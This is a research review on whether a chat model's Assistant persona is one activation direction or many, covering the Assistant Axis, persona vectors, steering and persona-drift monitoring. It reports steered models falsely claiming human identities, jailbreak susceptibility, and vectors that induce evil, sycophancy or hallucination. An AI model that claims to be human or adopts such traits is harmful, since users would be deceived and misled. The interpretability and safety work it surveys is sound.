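# Is a chat model's assistant character one direction or a distributed structure?

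## What it would mean for a character to be a direction

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, and its developers have trained it to answer as one character, a helpful AI assistant. Researchers who study the insides of such networks call this character the Assistant, and they disagree about how the network represents it. On one account, a single direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while it processes text) captures how far the model is in character at any moment. On another, the character has many parts, spread across different features and circuits, and no single direction can capture them all.

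The answer matters for safety. If one direction held the character, a developer could compute one number for each word the model produces, use it to watch for the model slipping into another character, and raise it whenever it fell too low. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a version of this in *The Assistant Axis* and found that it cut the rate of harmful or bizarre replies. If instead the parts can move separately, the number might stay normal even when one part is missing. For example, a model could stay helpful and plain-spoken but start telling users that it is human.

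### Where the Assistant comes from

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. The text comes from many speakers, and information about who is speaking helps predict the next words. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values, style and other characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who is formal at work and casual with friends still has one persona, because persona and situation together predict the behaviour. After pre-training alone, a network can continue a text in the voice of a physician or a villain, but it has no default voice.

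Post-training gives the network its assistant character. Developers fine-tune the network on curated conversations, then reward it for replies that people rate highly or that fit a written specification of the character. It is less clear how this affects the network's existing personas. Under the persona selection model, a hypothesis that *Story Imprinting* (2026) credits to Marks and colleagues, post-training selects one of the characters that the network already simulates and refines it. Lu and colleagues describe the Assistant as an amalgamation of many character types. If it is, it has no obvious reason to lie along one line, though training that always rewards the pieces together might make them behave like one.

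The model can still play other personas, such as a pirate, when a user asks, usually in an instruction at the start of the conversation. A persona played on request is called a role. Much of the evidence about how the model represents the Assistant internally comes from comparing its activations during default replies with its activations when it plays a role.

### Activations and directions

A chat model consists of a stack of layers. For each token, it carries a vector, which is a long list of numbers, up through the stack. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector at any layer is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens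 of thousands in large ones. No single entry is special, because rotating the whole space, along with the weights, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This is one reason to look for meaning in directions rather than in individual entries.

A direction is a fixed vector $w$ in this space, usually scaled to length 1. The *projection* of an activation $h$ on it is the dot product $w \cdot h$, the sum of the products of their matching entries. It measures how far $h$ lies along $w$. *Cosine similarity* divides the dot product by both lengths, $\frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|\,\|h\|}$, so it compares only the directions of the two vectors. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

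The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong form (all the features a network uses are directions) from a weak form (some are). The strong form has known counterexamples. For instance, two older language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week as points around a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that is not a direction doesn't rule out that others are. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset, and a claim about the Assistant needs to be just as specific.

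The commonest way to find a direction is the *difference of means*. A researcher runs the model on texts that have some property and on texts that lack it, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues is a vector of this kind, the average over default replies minus the average over many roles. *Principal component analysis* starts from one set of vectors instead of two groups. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to that, and so on. It also gives the share of the total variation that each direction accounts for. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes both methods as standard. In the second, researchers compute the difference within each of many contrasting pairs and use the leading component of those differences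 as the direction for the concept.

Once researchers have a direction $w$, they can use it to change the model's activations $h$. *Steering* adds a multiple of $w$ while the model runs, $h \to h + a\,w$, and researchers observe how the replies change. *Ablation* removes the component along $w$, $h \to h - (w \cdot h)\,w$, which leaves a projection of zero.

### Features and circuits

All these tools start from a property that somebody has thought to name. A *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a small auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions $D_1, D_2, \dots$ and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

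$$h \approx z_1 D_1 + z_2 D_2 + \dots + c$$

Here $c$ is a constant offset, and nearly all the strengths $z_i$ are zero on any given token. In its basic form, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, and this penalty keeps most strengths at zero. A *feature* is one dictionary entry together with its strength. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studies the Assistant using dictionaries with about 65,000 entries at each layer.

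A dictionary needs more entries than the activation has dimensions because of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain that a network can store more features than it has dimensions if few of them are active at once, but their directions then overlap. A projection on one feature's direction also picks up some cross-talk from every active feature that overlaps with it, so even a careful measurement of "how much Assistant" may include a little of other features.

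Features indicate what is present at some point in the network. A *circuit* is a chain of features and model components that computes one thing from another. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives the example of a model completing "Michael Jordan plays". One component carries the feature for "Michael" forward to the next word, where later layers combine it with "Jordan" and retrieve the stored association with basketball. Another component then carries that association to the end of the phrase, where the model predicts the next word.

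### Four claims that sound alike

"The Assistant is a direction" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

It may mean that one can *read* the character from the direction, because the projection is high when the model is being the Assistant and low when it is playing someone else. This claim is the easiest to support and the weakest. As Shi and colleagues point out, even untrained networks with random weights make many properties of their input readable in this way, so a successful reading does not show that the model uses what the researcher has read.

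It may mean that one can *steer* the character with the direction. This is a causal claim, and Lee and colleagues stress the difference between a representation forming in a network and the network using it to produce its output. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested whether the best direction for reading a concept is also the best for steering it, using three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. They built a continuous family of directions, from a discriminant designed to separate two groups as cleanly as possible to the plain difference of means, and compared them at equal side effects on unrelated text. The best reading and steering directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and steering worked better with directions nearer the difference of means.

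To see how this can happen, suppose a concept shifts two coordinates by 1 each, but unrelated variation gives the first a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4. The best readout weights the coordinates as (1, ¼) because the second is noisier, even though the concept moves both equally, along (1, 1). This arithmetic does not depend on the concept, but neither of Sadeghi and Becker's concepts was a persona, so applying their result to the Assistant is an inference.

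A much stronger claim is that the direction *encodes* the whole character, meaning that everything that makes the Assistant what it is lies along that direction. If so, two replies with the same projection onto it would come from the same character however much they differed in subject, and a researcher who kept the projection and scrambled every other persona-related difference would still get the Assistant. Successful steering does not establish this, because it shows that the direction is sufficient to move behaviour but does not rule out that other things could move it too.

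Finally, the direction may only switch on a mechanism that computes the character elsewhere. Beckmann and Butlin argue for something like this when they call persona directions "gateway features", which open access to circuits already present in the weights. They cite experiments in which steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has essentially no effect in late ones, as one would expect if the switch has to be set before those circuits run. On this view, reading and steering both succeed, but the claim about encoding is false because the content of the character, such as what a helpful reply to a grieving person looks like, is in the weights and not in the direction.

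### Why a contrast always returns one direction

Suppose being the Assistant consists of three independent features: offering help, speaking plainly, and saying it is an AI. Each feature has its own axis, at right angles to the others, and we measure it from its average over all the roles the model plays. The roles then average (0,0,0), with some above zero on a feature and some below. Suppose also that the Assistant averages (1,1,1).

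The difference of means is (1,1,1), which is a single direction even though three separate things differ. Scaled to length 1, it becomes roughly (0.577, 0.577, 0.577), and the Assistant's projection on it is $3/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.732$.

Two different roles can have the same projection. A human consultant who offers help and speaks plainly but does not claim to be an AI is (1,1,0). A cold robot that speaks plainly and says it is an AI but offers no help is (0,1,1). Both project to $2/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.155$, so someone who saw only that number would conclude that they depart equally from the Assistant and couldn't tell which one was talking. The difference between them, (1,0,−1), is perpendicular to the direction, so it doesn't affect the projection.

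Interventions look just as convincing. Steering from the average role by 1.732 along the direction produces all three features, and ablating the direction from the average Assistant removes them. A researcher who ran only these tests would have one direction that can be used to detect, produce and remove the character, even though the character was built from three features.

This becomes a problem when someone uses the direction to hold the character in place. Adding ⅓ to every feature raises the consultant's projection from 1.155 to the Assistant's 1.732 and gives (4/3, 4/3, 1/3). The projections now match, but the resulting character is more eager to help than the Assistant and still only a third of the way to saying that it is an AI.

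A different set of contrasts would expose the three parts. The Assistant minus the consultant is (0,0,1), and the Assistant minus the robot is (1,0,0), so those two directions have a cosine similarity of 0. If the character were one thing, every such contrast would point roughly the same way. Principal component analysis over many roles can also help, since it can return more than one component, but its result depends on which roles are included. It gives one component if every role is high on all three features or low on all three, and three components of equal size, with no main direction, if the features vary independently and by equal amounts across the roles.

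Real difference-of-means vectors turn out to be mixtures. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, took the vector that separates very unsafe replies from safe ones, trained a sparse autoencoder on the underlying differences, and found that the vector contained components related to refusing requests. Removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. A simple difference of means can also absorb irrelevant differences in topic, writing style or length between the two groups of texts, according to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). Lu and colleagues asked the default Assistant and the roles the same questions, which controls for the topic of the question. It cannot control for style, because style is part of what defines a role such as a pirate.

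### Why a dictionary can return too many features

Counting sparse-autoencoder features instead can lead to the opposite error, making the character look more distributed than it is, because a dictionary can split one thing into many features.

In the opposite case, the Assistant really is one direction, $u$. Every reply also has a topic, with its own direction $t_k$ at right angles to $u$, so an activation during an Assistant reply about cooking is $u + t_{\text{cooking}}$. A dictionary could rebuild this activation from two entries, one for the Assistant and one for cooking, each at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. It could also use a single entry of length 1 that points halfway between them, at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the single entry has the lower penalty. Given enough room, training will therefore tend towards an entry for "Assistant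 on cooking", another for "Assistant on tax law", and so on, with perhaps none for the Assistant as such. The number of entries then reflects the number of topics in the data.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives this behaviour from the training objective. A well-known case is base64, a way of writing data as text. A small dictionary has one feature for it, and a larger one has separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. Dorrell argues that an optimal dictionary must split such a hierarchy, so the split is no evidence about whether the network has a general notion of base64. Dorrell also argues that dictionaries keep refining their categories as they get wider.

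Shi and colleagues collect further cases. In artificial data with exactly two underlying features, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries scores better on the combined objective than the best two-entry dictionary over a wide range of penalty settings. In GPT-2 small, a simple binary property of word position was spread over at least ten features, each active on a small and seemingly arbitrary set of prompts. Another autoencoder had 593 entries near a single direction, though ablating that direction beyond the first token barely changed the model's output.

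The number of Assistant features is therefore a poor guide to how many parts the Assistant has, and Danilov and colleagues deliberately set a permissive threshold when selecting features, to allow for splitting. The angles between features are more informative. In the cooking example, any two of the split entries share the component $u$ and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The average of ten of them has a similarity of 0.95 with $u$. Three separate parts, as in the earlier example, would be at right angles to each other. Superposition distorts these angles in a real network, so researchers also have to steer with each feature separately and check whether the effects differ. Shi and colleagues found no study that had done this for the split position property in GPT-2 small.

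### Four views of the Assistant

Lu and colleagues hold that a model's personas differ mainly in their distance from the Assistant, and that one direction both measures and controls that distance. Chen and colleagues, among others working on persona vectors, describe a model's character through several directions, one for each trait, such as sycophancy or malice. Danilov and colleagues see a core of many features that differ from layer to layer, much of which remains when the model plays a role. The pseudonymous writer Janus, and later Murray Shanahan and colleagues, put forward the simulator view, which treats the model as an engine for producing characters, including the Assistant.

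Some of these views are compatible. A simulated character might well consist of many features, and a single direction might still be enough to switch it on.

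## The case for one direction: the Assistant Axis

The case for a single direction comes from Lu and colleagues, who had three chat models play several hundred characters, recorded the activations for each one, and looked for the directions along which the characters differed most. In all three models, the strongest direction ran from characters very unlike an assistant, such as bards and ghosts, to characters rather like one, such as reviewers and analysts. The models' default replies lay at the assistant-like end, even though the calculation had not included them.

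The argument depends largely on that detail. A difference of means always gives some direction, but the method did not guarantee that the main difference among the roles would also distinguish the Assistant from them.

### Mapping the characters

The three models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The developers have released the weights, so outside researchers can read and change the activations.

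Lu and colleagues used another chat model, Claude Sonnet 4, to help draw up a list of 275 roles, from *editor* and *gamer* to *oracle* and *hive*. Claude also wrote five system prompts (instructions a model receives before the conversation starts) for each role. The model being studied answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. Different characters should answer these questions differently. One question, for example, asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work. The researchers also collected 1,200 default replies by asking the same questions under four neutral prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no system prompt.

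Models do not always adopt the role they are given, so another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, sorted the replies into full, partial and no role-play. In full role-play, the model never mentions being an AI. In partial role-play, it still calls itself an AI but shows some of the role's attributes. The researchers discarded replies with no role-play, kept the full and partial ones separate, and dropped any group with fewer than ten replies. A role such as *robot* could therefore produce two vectors, "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". Each vector is the average of the residual stream at the middle layer over all the tokens in a group's replies.

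The following table shows the results of a principal component analysis of these vectors. The last three rows list some of the roles at the two ends of each component.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| First component | trickster, bard ↔ analyst, engineer | trickster, wanderer ↔ evaluator, reviewer | ghost, hermit ↔ tutor, reviewer |
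| Second component | chef, bartender ↔ synthesizer, theorist | swarm, hive ↔ teenager, amateur | swarm, hive ↔ teenager, amateur |
| Third component | archaeologist, collector ↔ teacher, tutor | caregiver, counselor ↔ hacker, spy | idealist, survivor ↔ robot, mathematician |

Several hundred vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions could have needed far more than 19 components. Beckmann and Butlin take the result to mean that persona space is rich enough to tell characters apart and small enough to have a structure people can study. The researchers repeated the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles and again needed few components: four for Gemma, four for Qwen and seven for Llama. The first trait component ran from traits expected of an assistant, such as *conscientious* and *calm*, to traits like *flippant* and *bitter*.

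The space is low-dimensional, but it has more than one dimension. It takes four components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, the most compact of the three, and nineteen in Llama.

### The Assistant at the edge

The researchers could not directly compare vectors from different models, because each model has its own activation space. Instead, they scored every role in each model by the cosine similarity between its vector and each component, then correlated the scores across models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was a moderate 0.56, and Gemma's component was almost unrelated to theirs. The three models, trained separately by different companies, therefore have the same main difference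 among characters, but their lesser differences are less alike.

The researchers then placed the default Assistant on this map. They rescaled each of the ten largest components so that the two most extreme roles sat at 0 and 1, and measured the Assistant's distance from the nearer end. A distance of 0.5 would put it in the middle. The Assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the other nine.

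The best evidence for the single-direction view is that the Assistant is extreme on the first component, along which the roles differ most, and unremarkable on the other nine. If it differed from other characters in many independent ways, one might expect it to be extreme on several components. The first component also looks much the same in Gemma before post-training, so post-training probably did not create it.

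The filtering may introduce a confound, though. With 275 roles and at most two vectors per role, at least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen must have contributed both a full and a partial vector. The partial vectors come from replies in which the model still says that it is an AI, so they are already partway to the Assistant. The contrast between full and partial role-play could therefore account for some of the first component, but probably not all of it, since the kinds of role at each end make sense without it. An analysis using only the full role-play vectors would show how much of the component remains.

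### From the first component to the axis

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the mean vector for the default replies and the mean vector for the roles. Lu and colleagues computed it at every layer using only the *full* role-play vectors, which avoids the confound. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. Two random directions in a space this large would have a cosine close to 0, so the match is far better than chance.

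The match between the axis and the first component is also far from perfect. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and means that about half of the axis's squared length (0.71 squared) lies along the first component. As much as half of what separates the Assistant from the average role could therefore lie in other directions. Some of it may lie along the lesser components, and some may be in features that every role lacks to the same degree, which an analysis of how roles differ from each other can't detect. Saying "I am an AI" is a plausible example, since full role-play excludes it by definition.

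People often confuse the two vectors. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic, which employs some of the paper's authors, uses the name "Assistant Axis" for the leading component in one place and for the difference of means in another. Beckmann and Butlin also use it for the leading component. The distinction hardly matters in the three main models, but the two vectors differed in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of Llama 3.3. Default replies did not fall at either end of that model's leading component, and steering with it gave ambiguous results. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means to anyone repeating the work. The abstract of the version they presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, calls the axis only a direction in activation space and no longer the leading component of persona space.

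The difference of means is at least easy to reproduce. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) re-extracted the English axis in Qwen 3 32B from a smaller set of roles and questions, and the result had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one. Two independent runs on the smaller set agreed with each other at 0.969, so the loss from using fewer roles was about the size of ordinary sampling noise. (Axes from other languages can differ a good deal more.)

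To interpret the axis, the researchers compared it with their trait vectors. In Qwen, the vectors for *transparent*, *grounded* and *flexible* pointed towards the Assistant, and those for *enigmatic*, *subversive* and *dramatic* pointed away. These traits describe manner as much as values or knowledge, which fits the idea that the axis separates a plain professional voice from a theatrical one.

### Steering away from the Assistant

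The evidence so far comes only from reading the axis. To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers ran what they call a role-susceptibility experiment. They picked 50 roles close to the Assistant end, such as *researcher*, *debugger* and *lawyer*. A model asked to play one of these roles usually does so while still calling itself an AI, so the experiment can test whether steering makes it stop calling itself one.

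For each role, the researchers combined four system prompts with five questions, including "Who are you?", "Where did you come from?" and "Are you a large language model?", for a total of 1,000 combinations across all roles. While the model answered, they pushed its activations away from the Assistant at every token in a middle layer, by an amount scaled to the typical size of an activation at that layer. Another model then judged whether the speaker seemed to be the AI assistant, a human, some nonhuman character, or a mystical voice.

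In all three models, stronger steering replaced the Assistant with another character more often. The new character varied by model.

When steered, Qwen was the most likely to take on a human identity. Asked where it came from while playing an economist, the unsteered model named its developer, Alibaba, while the steered model said it was born in São Paulo. As a debugger, the steered model introduced itself as Alex Carter, with over a decade of experience. Gemma rarely claimed to be human and more often took on nonhuman identities, many with software-like names. Llama was the most likely to drop the Assistant character, and it split about evenly between human and nonhuman ones. Even without steering, it already slipped into human roles often (its planner was called Ethan Thompson), although it usually admitted to role-playing when asked directly.

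With strong steering, the replies turned mystical. Gemma, playing a judge, announced, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". Llama, playing a planner, became Ka'zion, a name supposedly heard in the whispers of the cosmos. Qwen kept claiming human biographies for longer, but eventually, playing a debugger, it prayed to a god of code. Anthropic suggests that this style may be common to role-playing in general at its extreme. That seems reasonable, since steering this way pushes the model towards the average of all the roles and then well past it, where no actual role lies. The style may also partly reflect the list of roles, which included many oracles, wraiths and leviathans, and a list of ordinary occupations might have produced a less mystical one.

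The experiment supports the claim that the axis can steer the character, but all five questions are about identity. The result shows that the axis controls whether the model presents itself as an AI, but gives little evidence about whether the model stays helpful or honest while pretending to be Alex Carter. Steering *towards* the Assistant also made the models less likely to comply with role-play jailbreaks, which suggests that the axis affects more than identity.

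The experiment also doesn't show that the effect is specific to this direction. When the researchers steered with the first component instead, the results were similar, except that Qwen invented human lives more often and became mystical less often. Two vectors as much as 45 degrees apart can evidently produce similar effects.

### A different list gives a different first component

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, ran nearly the same procedure with other roles and got a different answer.

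Their list had 75 social roles at five levels, ranging from a worried parent through community organisers, hospital administrators and central bank governors to the president of the World Bank. They reused the 240 questions from the original study, with five prompts per role, and collected 90,000 replies from each model. They then subtracted the average of the two lowest levels from the average of the two highest to get a direction from small-scale to large-scale roles.

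This direction was almost identical to the first component. In Qwen 3 32B, one of the models in the original study, the cosine between the two was 0.98, and the first component explained 46% of the variance among the roles. The default Assistant was closest to the middle level, organisations, and well away from the edge. In two smaller models, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, Qin and colleagues compared their direction with the Assistant Axis and found cosines of only 0.23 and 0.35. Removing the Assistant Axis from the role vectors did not change the order of the five levels.

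So "the main way in which characters differ" depends on which characters are on the list. Qin and colleagues built their list to vary in scale, and it has no ghosts or tricksters, while the original study's list is much broader. But a chat model helped write both lists, and neither is a neutral sample of possible characters, if such a sample could exist. The second component in Qwen and Llama ran from *swarm* and *hive* to *teenager*, which looks a lot like a scale from collective to individual. Removing the fantastical roles might be enough to make it the first component.

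This evidence weakens the argument from the first component, which was the main reason to think that the difference of means captures more than the sum of whatever makes the Assistant different. It doesn't refute the axis as a difference of means. The two studies do agree on one point, that the Assistant sits somewhere in the middle on a scale from individual to collective.

### What the axis leaves out

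Even on the original map, roles as different as *angel* and *demon* are about equally far from the Assistant. A character could also be at the Assistant's end of the first component and still be far more solitary or blunt than the Assistant.

The three models' Assistants also differ. When Lu and colleagues looked for the traits closest to each model's default activation, they found *calm* and *methodical* for Gemma, *pensive* and *educational* for Qwen, and *diplomatic* and *supportive* for Llama. The first component is nearly the same in all three models, so it can't be the source of these differences.

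Refusing harmful requests is perhaps the Assistant's most familiar habit, and it seems to lie mostly off the axis. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) compared the axis with a direction associated with refusal in two small models. The cosines were −0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.06 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so less than 2% of the refusal direction's squared length lay along the axis, and that small part pointed away from the Assistant end. These results call for caution because Zhong and Li found the refusal direction by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it may partly represent the harmfulness of the request. They also used a simplified axis, which contrasts prompts that bring out the default character with prompts that disrupt it. Still, if one direction held the entire Assistant, we would expect at least some positive overlap.

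In 18,777 Assistant replies to real users' messages, Lu and colleagues found that the components of persona space together explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. The first component accounts for only part of that share. They suggest that the unexplained variation reflects content and syntax.

This is a weaker objection to the single-direction view than it looks, because we wouldn't expect persona to explain the difference between a reply about tax and a reply about soup. If anything, the figure is surprisingly high. The model was presumably in character for nearly all of these replies, so a measure of persona alone should have barely changed. Either the Assistant's manner varies quite a bit between ordinary replies, or the persona components also capture things like topic and format. Either way, a single reading is harder to interpret, because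 a change in the number may not mean a change of character.

The researchers write that the assumption that the Assistant corresponds to a linear direction is "likely flawed", because the network may represent some information nonlinearly. They also think that some aspects of the character are probably in the weights and never appear explicitly in the activations. That possibility fits the idea that the axis is a switch better than the idea that it contains the whole character. They add that their list of roles is likely incomplete, that the models did not always play the roles well, and that they labeled the components after the first mainly by looking at which roles scored high or low.

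Few researchers claim that the axis *is* the Assistant. The paper concludes that the character is "linked to" a linear representation. Danilov and colleagues, who argue for a structure of many features, built a similar direction for their own experiments but used it "only as a measurement scale". Researchers disagree about how much of the character the axis leaves out, and whether the missing part matters for safety.

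### Models nobody has tested

The original study used three dense models, in which every token passes through all of the weights. Many large systems instead use a mixture of experts, where each token passes through only some of the weights. None of the three models was at the frontier when the paper appeared, and none produced long chains of reasoning before answering (the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode). As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an extraction of the axis from a frontier, reasoning or mixture-of-experts model. The later studies described here used open models of 70 billion parameters or fewer.

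There is a hint that larger models may be less tidy. Within each of the two families that Qin and colleagues tested, the first component explained less of the variance among roles in the larger model. It fell from 53% to 46% between Qwen 3 8B and 32B, and from 42% to 31% between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. They also computed an effective number of components, which equals $k$ when the variance is spread evenly over $k$ of them:

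$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$. The effective number of components rose from 3.4 in the smaller Qwen model to 4.4 in the larger one, and from 5.0 to 8.6 in Llama. Two sizes per family are weak evidence of a trend, and these are components of social scale. But the original study also needed the most components for its largest model. If the pattern continues, a single number would describe less of the variation among characters in the larger models that most people use.

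*ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift during long coding sessions in some of the 23 frontier models it tested, with strong and weak cases among both reasoning and non-reasoning models. It measured the drift from the models' replies, so it does not show whether an Assistant Axis tracks the drift. Testing that requires access to the activations, which only the developers have for closed models.

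## The case for several trait directions

A model can depart from the Assistant character by turning cold, flattering the user or inventing facts, and a single number for its distance from the Assistant would not show which had happened. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each trait its own direction, called a persona vector. On this view, if $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the trait directions, the list of projections $(v_1 \cdot h, \dots, v_k \cdot h)$ describes the model's character. The number of traits $k$ is larger than one but far smaller than the number of entries in $h$.

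*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the Assistant's traits. Another model scored an unsteered chat model's replies from 0 to 100 on each of ten traits. The chat model scored 96 for *calm*, 94 for *dependable* and 91 for *compassionate*, but 45 for *outgoing*, 13 for *nervous* and 3 for *careless*.

This is compatible with the Assistant Axis, because a model's character can be measured along that axis as well as along several trait directions. But the several-trait view requires the traits to be separable, so a model must be able to change on one without changing on the others.

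### From a description to a vector

Chen and colleagues automated the search for trait directions with a method that Feng and colleagues describe step by step. A researcher supplies only the name of a trait and a short description. A chat model uses these to write five pairs of system prompts, forty questions likely to bring out the trait, and a scoring guide. Each pair has one prompt to elicit the trait and one to suppress it. The method uses half of the questions to find the vector and the other half to check it.

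The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100. The researchers drop replies that ignored their instruction, because a refusal to be evil, for example, doesn't show the trait that the average of evil replies is meant to capture. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the remaining replies that show the trait and for those that don't. The researchers compute one candidate vector per layer and keep the one that steers the model best.

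A contrast always returns some direction, so the evidence that the direction represents a trait comes from further tests. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports such tests on two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the vector for evil made the models talk about unethical acts, adding the one for sycophancy made them flatter the user, and adding the one for hallucination made them invent information. The researchers also wrote system prompts that discouraged or encouraged a trait to varying degrees, and found that the projection onto that trait's vector just before a reply predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait. They ran smaller experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism, and used the vectors to track changes of character during fine-tuning.

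### Fifty-three traits in two models

Seven traits are a small set to build a character from. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The traits came from therapy (*empathy*, for example), general conversation (*sarcastic*), primary-school teaching (*patient*) and work as an AI agent (*resourceful*).

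They steered with each vector at strengths from 0 to 2.5, in steps of 0.5, and had gpt-oss-20b score the replies from 0 to 100. A trait counts as *natural* if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points at full strength. It counts as *steerable* if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points. It counts as *intractable* if it starts below 70 and gains less than 10 points, or if the method fails to produce a usable vector for it. The table gives the number of traits in each group and the average gain in points.

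| Setting | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Average gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus *evil* | 11.3 |
| Teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agent work (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

Steering raised exaggerated and unwelcome traits most. In Qwen, *hyperbolic* gained 42 points, *impolite* 41 and *hallucinating* 39, while *trustworthiness* gained 0.1. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 therapy traits desirable in a clinician, and those seven included all six natural traits in both models. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering affects departures from a model's trained defaults but barely affects the defaults themselves.

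The conclusion needs a qualification, because a trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer in the opposite direction, where the score could change much more. Feng and colleagues did, and subtracting the vector for *calm* lowered the calm score from 96 to 55. So some of the Assistant's default traits have directions that affect behaviour, even if adding them changes nothing.

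The method can also fail outright. Adding the humour vector made gpt-oss-20b 27 points less humorous. Zeng and colleagues could not extract an *evil* vector from the model because it refused to write the evil replies that the contrast requires. They instead extracted one from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous, then added it to the original. The average evil score rose to 62 at the best layer, with a standard deviation of 44, so some replies must have been very evil and others harmless. Where the model still refused, it had first written in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content. A failure to extract a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks one.

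### Steering two traits at once

If traits were independent, a model steered towards two of them should show both. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at full strength in the same layer. A pair is *constructive* if both traits score at least 50 and neither falls more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. It is *dominant* if one trait stays at 50 or above while the other falls by more than 20, and *destructive* if both fall by more than 20. Of the pairs, 64 were constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive.

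The first figure makes the traits look more independent than they are. In 29 of the 64 constructive pairs, at least one trait was natural, so the model would have shown it without a vector. A fairer test is the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable. Of these, 35 combined cleanly, one trait dominated in 45, and both collapsed in 40. All the destructive pairs were in this group, including some that sound compatible, such as *evil* and *sarcastic*.

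However, a failed combination doesn't prove that the two traits share a mechanism. Some pairs, like *somber* and *humorous*, clash in meaning, and a reply can't easily be both. Adding a second vector can also steer the model harder, and hard enough steering in any direction degrades its replies. Two vectors of equal length at right angles add up to one 1.41 times as long. At a cosine of 0.24, the average for the destructive pairs, the sum is 1.57 times as long. The average cosine was only 0.13 for the constructive pairs and −0.02 for the dominant ones, so the destructive pairs may have failed because they were steered hardest. Zeng and colleagues did not test this by replacing the second vector with a random one of the same length.

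### Do traits have separate directions?

Feng and colleagues are the most optimistic about separate trait directions. They extracted vectors for both ends of each of the Big Five, the standard dimensions of human personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They describe the traits as approximately orthogonal, meaning that their vectors are nearly at right angles. They then steered the model with sums and differences of these vectors and tested it on scenarios adapted from a personality questionnaire. Adding *outgoing* and *compassionate* together raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting *compassionate* from *outgoing* kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. For most vectors, the score rose almost in proportion to the steering strength.

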